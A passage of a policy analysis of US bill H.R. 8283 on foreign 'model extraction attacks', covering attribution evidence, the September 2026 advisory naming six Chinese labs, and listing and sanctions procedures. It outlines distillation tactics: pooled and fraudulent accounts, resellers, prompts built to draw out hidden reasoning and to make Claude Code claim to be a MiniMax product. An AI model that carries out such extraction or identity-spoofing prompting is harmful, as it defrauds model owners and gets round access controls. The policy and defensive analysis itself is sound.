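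Independent contractors are harder to classify. Suppose the Hangzhou lab hires a Malaysian firm, gives it a list of prompts and pays for each answer. Those instructions are evidence that the firm is working under the lab's direction, but the firm's querying could also be an attack in its own right. To blame the lab, officials would need the contract, the prompt list or a witness's testimony about who planned the work.

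The bill has a gap for overseas resellers. Section 4 directs the government to determine which *entities of concern* are fraudulent account network providers. A Singaporean reseller with Singaporean owners can meet the definition of a provider without being an entity of concern, because selling accounts to a Chinese lab does not mean acting under the lab's direction. If the reseller also saves answers to sell as training data, it is probably carrying out an extraction attack, which would make it an entity of concern. If it only sells access, the government apparently cannot name it in the assessment.

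This is a serious omission because transfer stations depend on access from outside China. Congress could fix it by asking which *foreign entities* are fraudulent account network providers. Even then, investigators would need other governments' help to get business records and question witnesses. Just Security likewise argues that disrupting these networks will require working with allies and partners.

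The assessment must also identify the countries the attacks came from. If a lab in Hangzhou rents servers in Japan, the query log will show Japanese internet addresses, and a count based on those addresses would make Japan look like a source of attacks. Officials should therefore record where the servers are separately from where the people who directed the querying are.

### Help from a government

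Section 4(b)(3) calls for identifying which agencies or instrumentalities of countries of concern have provided "material assistance" to the entities that the assessment identifies. The bill does not define the phrase. On any ordinary reading, it would include supplying stolen credentials, paying for query accounts or running servers to disguise them, but not knowing about a campaign and not intervening.

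The difficult cases involve general support. The provision refers to assistance to the *entities*, so it does not literally require the help to be related to extraction. In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers receive support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. If all such support counts, officials will easily find material assistance to a large Chinese lab, but they will learn almost nothing from it about the government's part in the querying.

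A more useful assessment would separate government support for a company from government help with an attack. To show that a government helped with an attack, officials would need evidence such as a tasking order, a dedicated payment or messages between the company and a ministry. They would also have to rule out that a government official had only asked a lab to build a better model, without knowing how it would do so.

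### What cyber attribution adds

Intelligence agencies have long had to connect computer activity to companies and governments. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, separates how probable a conclusion is from how confident analysts are in it. "Likely" means a probability of roughly 55–80%, while high, moderate or low confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning. Agencies can also disagree openly, as in January 2017, when the CIA and FBI had high confidence that the Russian government had tried to improve Donald Trump's election chances and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

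H.R. 8283 requires a "determination" but no statement of confidence. Officials could still state their confidence in each step in the attribution. They might have high confidence that a group of accounts had one operator, moderate confidence that the operator worked for a particular lab, and low confidence that a state body helped. A single rating for all the steps would hide those differences. In its February report, Anthropic attributed each of three campaigns to a specific lab "with high confidence", but that phrase covers both the accounts and the lab behind them.

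Some hacking accusations also have much wider support than the distillation accusations. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other agencies published an advisory, based on investigations in several countries, about Chinese state-sponsored hacking that overlaps with a group known as Salt Typhoon (CISA, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) lists ten countries whose governments and industry supplied intelligence, and reports that the hackers used several Chinese companies. The advisory explained how the hackers entered networks, so other organizations could look for similar traces on their own equipment.

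Outsiders have much less to check in a distillation case. The main records are the query logs of a few American companies that compete with the companies they accuse. That gives the government good reason to examine the original logs instead of relying on a company's summary, although it does not make the logs unreliable.

### The State Department's warning, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, the day after the White House published its memorandum, the State Department reportedly sent a cable telling US diplomats to warn other governments about alleged extraction by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* quotes the cable's instruction to raise "concerns over adversaries’ extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models". According to Just Security, the department also sent Beijing a formal message.

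The White House memorandum had accused foreign entities, mostly in China, without naming a company. The State Department cable named three, but Anthropic had already named the same three in February. The reported wording of the cable includes no account numbers, query dates or explanation of how the government had checked the names. The State Department may have had its own intelligence, or it may have repeated the American companies' findings.

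PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy had already called the general accusation "pure slander". Neither side offered evidence that would let an outsider determine who had operated the accounts.

The cable alone would not support a determination under the bill against any of the three companies, but it would give officials a reason to request Anthropic's logs and OpenAI's records of the alleged DeepSeek employees. Those records could support a determination if they matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's public descriptions.

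### Moonshot and Fable, July 2026

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X on 22 July that "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026). According to the post, Moonshot did this to develop Kimi K3. Johnson quotes a further claim that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" to switch quickly between methods of access and avoid detection.

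Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. An internal platform would not appear directly in Anthropic's logs, so the government probably relied on either a source with knowledge of Moonshot's systems or an inference from how Moonshot's traffic moved between accounts. A source would be much better evidence. The post also did not include the number of accounts, sample prompts, dates or a level of confidence.

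According to the public dates, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 37 days later, on 16 July. Moonshot says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and it could hardly have trained such a large model from scratch in that time. It could plausibly have used Fable's answers in the final stage, when developers train a nearly finished model on worked examples, and this could have improved K3 considerably. But most of K3's training must have taken place without Fable.

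Quartz (2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. If true, this may matter under export controls on chips, but it does not help show who queried Fable. A company can train on restricted chips without copying another company's model, and it does not need advanced chips to collect a model's answers.

Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment before publication. Its website said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 overall, which neither admits nor denies the accusation. China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It said the American actions "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing", and amount to a double standard. It pointed to the short interval between American and Chinese releases, and said that many American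 companies had distilled Chinese models.

The complaint about evidence fairly described Kratsios's post, though Anthropic had by then published details of an earlier Moonshot campaign. The argument from the short interval is weaker. Moonshot probably did not build K3 entirely from Fable's answers in that time, but it could have used them in final training, which can take only weeks. The alleged American distillation would be no defense under H.R. 8283, which protects only closed models with American owners, but it does support the ministry's political point that Washington would punish conduct abroad that it tolerates at home.

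The Chinese Ministry of Commerce also defended distillation in general, saying that large American multinationals describe it as widely used in the industry. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that translated the statement, noted that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. The general defense is not an admission by Moonshot, because distillation could be common in the industry even if Moonshot had never done it, or had done it only with permission.

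The July post would justify an investigation but not a finding. Anthropic's September report, which described Moonshot forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, greatly strengthened the case that Moonshot had extracted capabilities from Claude models. Investigators could test that description while the forwarding continued by sending Kimi a unique sentence as an ordinary customer and checking whether it appeared in Claude's log. A match would connect Moonshot's service to a particular Claude account without relying on addresses or payment cards.

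If Anthropic's logs support what it published, officials could probably determine that Moonshot carried out an extraction attack. Moonshot is based in Beijing, and Anthropic's terms exclude users there. The narrower claim that Fable helped produce K3 would still need evidence from Moonshot or tests of the model. The bill does not require that evidence, but the government should not publish the claim as established without it.

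### Six companies named in September 2026

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA released a joint advisory about Chinese AI companies that distill American models on an industrial scale. Its number is AA26-251A, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

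SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the accusations in detail, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds how many models Moonshot allegedly copied.

| Company | American models it allegedly queried | Alleged use | Notable detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | R1 and V3 | Prompts designed to obtain hidden reasoning |
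| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Kimi K2 and K3 | Links Fable 5 to K3 and GPT-4o to K2 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Qwen | Focus on customer service and multi-step tasks |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | M2 | Prompts trying to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 variants | Step 4 | Pools of employee accounts with sessions spread among them |
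| Z.AI, also called Zhipu | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning skills | Billions of tokens |

The details about StepFun are the most useful for attribution. One employee's Claude account is weak evidence against a company, but a system that spreads work across many employees' accounts suggests that someone in the company organized it. Officials would still need to show that the accounts were used to collect training data and not just to give programmers a cheap coding tool.

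The MiniMax prompts are also some evidence of which company was involved, because they name its product. A developer training a model on Claude's answers might tell Claude to call itself a MiniMax product so that the new model would not learn to say "I am Claude". But the same prompt would be useful to a company that passed Claude's answers to customers under its own brand, which would not clearly involve training.

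SecureWorld reports that DeepSeek's alleged campaign fed the training of R1 and V3, and lists Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among its targets. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those four models was available, so they could have contributed only to later versions of R1 and V3, or to other models. Some GPT-4 variants existed early enough to have contributed to the first releases. An official finding would have to match each set of queries to a particular model version.

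The advisory also lists accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. The agencies considered these volumes far above legitimate use. That may be true of millions of queries, but the Beijing benchmarking team in the earlier example sent 5,000 questions on one subject without training any model. A more cautious accusation would rely mainly on the payment records and shared infrastructure, and use query volume as supporting evidence.

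The agencies' evidence also overlaps with what the companies had already published. The agencies cited MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had described in February. The public accounts do not show whether the government confirmed this claim from original records or repeated it from Anthropic, so the government's account may not be a second source. It is also unclear whether the House committee had independent evidence for its November statement that "federal investigations" had found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The committee received classified briefings and lists a classified annex, but its review also drew on the September advisory.

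The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". If "likely" has the meaning given in Directive 203, they saw a 55–80% probability that officials knew about the campaigns. They did not claim that officials ordered them. SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop goes further and describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by China's leaders. Awareness alone would not establish material assistance under the bill, so the advisory does not settle the question in section 4(b)(3).

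None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development but did not dispute particular accounts or dates. The companies' silence is not evidence against them, since lawyers often advise clients not to answer accusations when sanctions are possible.

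The agencies also advised providers to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. A provider can do this on suspicion because it can reverse the decision, although an innocent customer may get worse answers in the meantime. A government should have better evidence before it names a company, since people may still associate the company with the accusation long after it is corrected.

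Officials would have some advantages in turning the advisory into findings under H.R. 8283. All six companies have their headquarters in China, which makes them entities of concern, and any queries they sent to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would normally have broken a location restriction. Officials would still have to prove who operated the accounts and why.

The published details would probably support a full investigation of all six companies. Anthropic's separate counts for Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI give investigators specific traffic to examine, as do OpenAI's allegations about DeepSeek employees. For StepFun and MiniMax, the account pools and prompts are promising leads. Officials may already have enough classified evidence to make determinations, but an outsider could not verify a determination against any of the six from the public evidence alone.

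### What is alleged about Russia

The bill names both Russia and China as countries of concern, but the public accusations are almost exclusively about China. The main exception is OpenAI's February memo, in which, the Taipei Times reports, the company cited activity on its platform and described distillation as largely tied to China "and occasionally Russia".

OpenAI's reported statement does not name any Russian company, model or state agency. It also does not give the number of accounts or exchanges. None of the six companies in the September advisory or the three in the State Department's April warning is Russian.

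OpenAI's phrase would justify asking OpenAI for its records, but it could not support a finding against anyone. A Russian address might belong to a lab, to a programmer using ChatGPT for ordinary work, or to a server rented by someone in another country. Officials would have to start with the accounts and prove each step connecting them to a named company, as they would for a company in China.

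## From a finding to a public list and sanctions

Suppose H.R. 8283 became law on 1 January 2027, and the Hangzhou lab had run its 500 false accounts from October to December 2026. Commerce would have until 30 June 2027 to decide whether the lab had carried out a model extraction attack. The consequences could range from an entry on a website to a freeze on the lab's American property.

### The timetable

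| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| From January 2027 | Confidential reports and consultation | AI companies choose whether to take part |
| By 30 June (day 180) | Assessment identifying attackers and account providers | Commerce, in coordination with other agencies |
| By 30 July (day 210) | Report to Congress; public guidance | Commerce, in coordination with other agencies |
| By 30 July (day 210) | Vote on additions to the Entity List | End-User Review Committee, by majority |
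| No deadline | Attackers List | Commerce, in coordination with other agencies |
| After a finding | Freeze on property under IEEPA | The president, who may decline |
| About July 2028, 2029 and 2030 | Updated reports to Congress | Commerce, in coordination with other agencies |

These deadlines are in sections 4 and 5 of the April text from the U.S. House of Representatives, and the June text keeps them.

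In January, the American provider could send Commerce its logs of the 500 accounts. The bill requires a channel for such reports but sets no date for opening it. Commerce must also consult other companies, academics and industry groups, but it does not have to contact the accused lab.

The other agencies are the members of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which normally settles disputes over export licenses. Besides Commerce, its main members are the State, Defense and Energy Departments. The bill requires Commerce to coordinate with them but does not give them a vote on the assessment or specify what happens if one of them rejects a finding.

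The report to Congress must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and Commerce does not have to publish it. The guidance must be public and cover how to detect, prevent and respond to attacks, but the assessment only has to examine methods of detection. IAPS wants Congress to fix this mismatch.

Commerce would publish the lab's name in the Attackers List on its website for up to five years. The list can also include individuals, such as a manager who directed the queries. It covers only attacks "in the past year", and the bill does not specify the date from which to count. If Commerce counted back from 30 June 2027, the campaigns in Anthropic's February 2026 report would be too old, and only about the last month of Alibaba's alleged querying from May to July 2026 would count. The list also leaves out resellers that only supply accounts, although the assessment must identify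 them.

IEEPA normally requires the president to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat before freezing property. Some sanctions laws waive that step, but this bill does not. The president could declare a new emergency or try to rely on the one that Barack Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, which later presidents renewed.

### Why the evidence may be thin

AI companies hold most of the evidence, and the bill does not require them to share it. A company might stay silent to avoid admitting that its defenses failed, or because the suspect is a large customer. It has more reason to report a foreign lab whose models compete with its own. A complete set of logs could still prove an accusation, but Commerce may receive only the logs that support it.

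Commerce would also have few people to check them. The Congressional Budget Office expects it to need five more employees, which together with operating expenses would cost $35 million through 2031, or about $7 million a year. For a campaign as large as Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, a team of five would probably have to rely on the provider's own grouping of accounts and check samples of it.

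The bill provides for reporting only from companies to Commerce. The budget office describes a duty to share information about threats with model owners, but the bill's text contains no such duty. Just Security presumes that information would flow both ways in practice.

IAPS also points out that the bill does not expressly let Commerce pass companies' reports to other agencies. The officials who vote on the Entity List come from several departments and would need to see those reports. The June text does not add this permission. A company might share less if it didn't know who would read its logs, so Congress should also specify how the other agencies must protect the logs.

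Toner told the Senate that measures against distillation, such as sharing threat intelligence, should also help with other threats. That is a good reason to build the channel even if the government never sanctions anyone. A provider can act on a warning about a stolen payment card without knowing which lab used it.

### Antitrust law and the Latta amendment

Companies could fill some gaps by comparing evidence. If the Hangzhou lab had split its 500 accounts evenly between two providers, each would see only 250. Matching payment cards could show both providers that one buyer had paid for all 500.

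Antitrust law makes AI companies' lawyers cautious about sharing information because it prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which some coordination has taken place. But Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty over antitrust rules still limited what companies shared about distillation. According to the Just Security article, narrow exchanges of security data would probably be lawful, but companies would have to analyze each case.

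The author's organization, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for guidance modeled on a 2014 statement, in which the two agencies said antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress turned that position into law the following year. Guidance would be quicker than a statute, but a later administration could withdraw it, and it would not stop a private company from suing.

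In June, Representative Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed a statutory exemption as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would let companies exchange information in good faith about AI security risks. It covers "systematic querying" designed to distill a model if the querying benefits China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or a company that one of them owns, controls or directs. It also covers querying that creates a substantial risk of certain serious harms, such as help with biological weapons.

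Two providers could probably use the exemption to investigate the Hangzhou lab. They would have to argue that its querying benefited China, because a private lab may not be under state control. They could not use the exemption to investigate the Lisbon start-up that trained a tax assistant. The definition covers the "potential" for such querying, which should help companies that share data before they know who is responsible.

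A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to prevent its use for other purposes. The amendment does not permit boycotts, so two providers could compare the payment cards used for suspicious accounts but should decide separately whether to ban the customer. It also does not permit them to exchange price information, even though an unusually low price can help identify a reseller of stolen access.

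The Attorney General or the FTC could seek an injunction if either determined that companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". That wording doesn't remove all of the uncertainty, so guidance would be useful even if the amendment became law.

Latta's text also contains a much broader exemption, which would let companies jointly delay or limit the release of AI models to reduce security risks if they first notified the Attorney General and the FTC. That raises a far larger competition issue than a list of payment cards does, and Congress could let companies share evidence without including this exemption.

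The amendment almost certainly did not reach the House floor. The House Republican Cloakroom's list of amendments is mostly alphabetical by sponsor, and it goes from Langworthy to Lee with no entry between them, where this amendment's sponsor would appear.

Sharing more information would help companies find attacks, but it could make their reports less independent. If two providers discuss their evidence and then both accuse the same lab, Commerce may be receiving the same analysis twice. It should ask each provider what it had found before that discussion.

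### What officials would have to prove

Neither House version of the bill sets a standard of proof for the "determination" Commerce must make in the assessment. The latest House version also gives an accused company no notice, no right to reply and no way to ask for removal from the Attackers List.

The Entity List's rules are also strict on foreign companies, but they are more complete.

| | Attackers List | Entity List |
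|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | No standard | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts |
| Notice before listing | Not required | Not required |
| Chance to reply | None in the bill | After listing, in a request for removal |
| Removal | No procedure; publication for up to five years | Unanimous vote of the committee |
| Direct legal effect | None | Exporters need a license |

IAPS quotes the Entity List standard as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". The facts must point to activities against American national security or foreign policy interests. This is a low standard, but officials must be able to state the facts that led them to suspect a company.

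A listed company can write to the End-User Review Committee and explain why it should be removed. The committee has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and from the Treasury where appropriate. A majority can add a company, but removal must be unanimous, so one department can keep a company on the list even if the others agree that listing it was a mistake. At the April meeting where it approved H.R. 8283, the House Foreign Affairs Committee also considered a bill to speed up additions and removals, according to the committee Democrats' *Markup of Various Measures 4.22.26* (2026).

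The standard matters because attribution is rarely certain. In the earlier example, three fairly strong links between the accounts and the Hangzhou lab gave a combined probability of about 68%. That would probably count as reasonable cause, and it would meet the usual "more likely than not" standard in a civil lawsuit. But if Commerce named ten companies on evidence of that strength, about three would be innocent. With evidence at 95%, about one company in 20 would be innocent.

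Commerce could write a listing standard and removal process for the Attackers List into its regulations, as it has for the Entity List, and nothing in H.R. 8283 would stop it. It would be safer for Congress to require these rules, because the department could otherwise publish the first names before writing any.

A company on the Attackers List might also be able to sue. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions, but H.R. 8283 does not extend that exemption to the new list. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Defense Department's designation of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The judge found the department's evidence inadequate because it consisted largely of an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. The department later removed Xiaomi from its list. Courts have since upheld the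 department's designations of other Chinese companies, so the chance to sue may not make up for the lack of a removal procedure.

### How much evidence to publish

In a July 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado calls for a public summary of the evidence behind each name on the Attackers List. The article warns that the names would probably be based on AI companies' disclosures without independent verification, and that secret evidence could harm wrongly identified organizations and invite legal challenges abroad.

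The bill would make such a summary difficult. When Commerce publishes the list, it may not disclose a model owner's confidential information without the owner's express permission. An American company could therefore give Commerce the evidence against a foreign rival and then refuse to let the rival see it.

Commerce has good reasons to keep some evidence secret. If it revealed which prompt exposed the 500 accounts, the lab would change it. A quotation from an internal message could identify the employee who leaked it. The logs may also contain private conversations of people who used the same reseller but had nothing to do with the lab.

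A summary can leave out these details. For the Hangzhou lab, Commerce could state that about 500 accounts in the names of invented Singaporean companies sent three million questions to a named model between October and December 2026. It could add that payment records connected the accounts to the lab and that officials had examined the original logs, and it could state how confident they were in each conclusion. The lab could then check its records for those months and respond. The summary would not reveal how the detector works, and Anthropic has already published similar counts of accounts and exchanges.

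The lab could not test evidence that remained secret. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) suggests a partial solution. The president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but did not require the government to disclose classified material. Ralls had property in the United States, and a foreign lab without any may have no such constitutional right. Congress could give such labs a similar right by statute and have an independent reviewer with a security clearance check the classified evidence.

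Just Security makes a good case that the bill would still improve on current practice. Entity List and IEEPA decisions usually depend on undisclosed records, and a report to Congress would make some of that evidence public. Johnson reported that the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July. Kratsios did not have to apply any statutory definition or report to Congress. Another Center for Data Innovation article notes that existing law has no structured process for identifying and designating distillers. H.R. 8283 would create one, and adding a few sentences to the bill could make that process much fairer.

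### The vote that leaves out the first attackers

Section 5(a) requires the End-User Review Committee to vote by day 210 on whether to add certain entities to the Entity List. These are the entities that officials identify under section 4(e), which concerns attacks after the initial assessment is complete. Section 5(a) does not mention section 4(b)(1), which covers the attackers in the initial assessment.

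The Hangzhou lab stopped querying in December 2026. If Commerce names it in an assessment that ends on 30 June 2027, the bill does not require a vote on the lab, because the vote due by 30 July would concern only attacks in the 30 days after the assessment. Officials would have to detect, attribute and review those attacks within the same 30 days. If Commerce finished the assessment early, the period would be longer, but it would still exclude the lab's past attacks.

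Section 5(b) lets the president freeze the property of entities that officials identify under either provision. The bill authorizes this harsher penalty for the lab but does not require a vote on the milder one, which the drafters probably did not intend. Just Security and IAPS describe the vote as if it covered everyone in the assessment.

Later House texts do not fix the problem. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), which the committee adopted in April, only reassigns duties among officials. The June text repeats the provision with new section numbers and also sets no deadline for votes on attackers that Commerce identifies after day 210.

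The mistake would remove the committee's obligation to decide whether to add the lab to the Entity List, though the committee could still add it under its existing powers. Congress could restore that obligation by adding section 4(b)(1) to the provision and requiring a vote within 30 days of each finding.

### The cost of an error

Being on the Attackers List carries no direct legal penalty, but a wrongly named company could still lose customers, investors and suppliers. Banks and cloud companies might drop it as a precaution, since the bill allows the president to freeze its property later.

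Wrongly adding a company to the Entity List has immediate legal effects. American suppliers would need a license to send the company goods, software or technology covered by the export regulations, and IAPS expects officials to refuse by default. The rules also cover some foreign-made products with American components or technology. A Chinese lab already faces restrictions on the most advanced chips, so the change would be much greater for the Lisbon start-up, which could lose access to ordinary servers it had always bought freely.

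The committee must also consider affiliates, which the bill defines by ownership of 50% or more, "directly or indirectly". It gives no method for calculating indirect ownership. Suppose the Hangzhou lab owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a hospital software firm. Multiplying the shares gives the lab 36% of the software firm. But the Treasury's sanctions rules would count the holding company's whole 60%, because the lab owns more than half of that company. Under those rules, the software firm would be an affiliate, even if it had never used an American model.

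The bill also does not specify whether an affiliate must be a company that the attacker owns, so the term could include a parent that owns half of the attacker. The committee would still have to vote to add each affiliate and could decline to add one that had no part in the querying. A freeze under IEEPA would be less selective, because the Treasury normally applies it automatically to companies at least half owned by blocked parties.

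**American cloud companies.** If a lab were added to the Entity List, cloud companies would have to check whether their customers included the lab or its affiliates. Just Security warns that businesses that resell API access or host other companies' models would have to do the same. A freeze would also interrupt payments and hosting contracts. Willful violations of IEEPA can be punished by up to 20 years in prison, so a cautious company may close the account of anyone with a similar name or address.

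The budget office expects these costs to be well below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a mandate on private companies as expensive. It assumes that very few entities will be affected. The costs could be much higher if a later administration applied the definition to every foreign company that breaks a ban on training.

**Users of Chinese open models.** Putting a lab on the Entity List would not normally stop an American company from downloading the lab's published weights, because the list restricts exports to the lab. The effect of a freeze would be less clear, because a company that runs Moonshot's Kimi on its own servers sends Moonshot no queries but may owe license fees or depend on a license in which Moonshot has a legal interest.

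IEEPA exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and users could argue that the exemption covers published weights, though the law on this is unsettled. Just Security recommends general licenses, which permit a category of transactions, and time for companies to wind down contracts. The Treasury could use a general license to let existing users keep running weights they had already downloaded while prohibiting new payments to the lab. Without one, the American company Cursor, which built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi, might have to replace it because of something Moonshot did.

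### Discretionary or automatic sanctions

The House bill leaves both penalties to officials' judgment, while the Senate's BLADE Act would make them mandatory unless the president waived them. An earlier Just Security article recommends starting with the Entity List and moving to IEEPA sanctions if the labs continue.

Discretion gives the president leverage and also limits the damage from weak evidence. Commerce could list a reseller's customer, receive records showing that the customer had only used the model to write software, and remove the name before anyone lost property. If penalties were automatic, they would follow the first finding, and a company might have to correct the mistake while suppliers refused to ship to it.

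The main argument against discretion is that a government may never act, or may trade sanctions away in negotiations over something else, and a lab that expects no penalty has little reason to stop improper querying. The US security agencies named six Chinese companies in September. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to the newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

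Automatic listing might not stop improper querying either. Commerce put Zhipu, one of the six companies, on the Entity List in January 2025 over its alleged role in China's military modernization. The agencies later accused it of extracting answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out more than a year after the listing. The Entity List restricts what suppliers can send a company, and Commerce has not generally treated remote use of software as an export. The Center for Data Innovation also warns that labs with state backing may accept sanctions and carry on.

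Discretionary penalties are the better choice because the definition is so broad and there is no standard of proof. Congress could reduce the risk of inaction by requiring officials to explain in writing whenever they identify an attacker and impose neither penalty. The explanation could be classified if publishing it would expose a source or disrupt negotiations.
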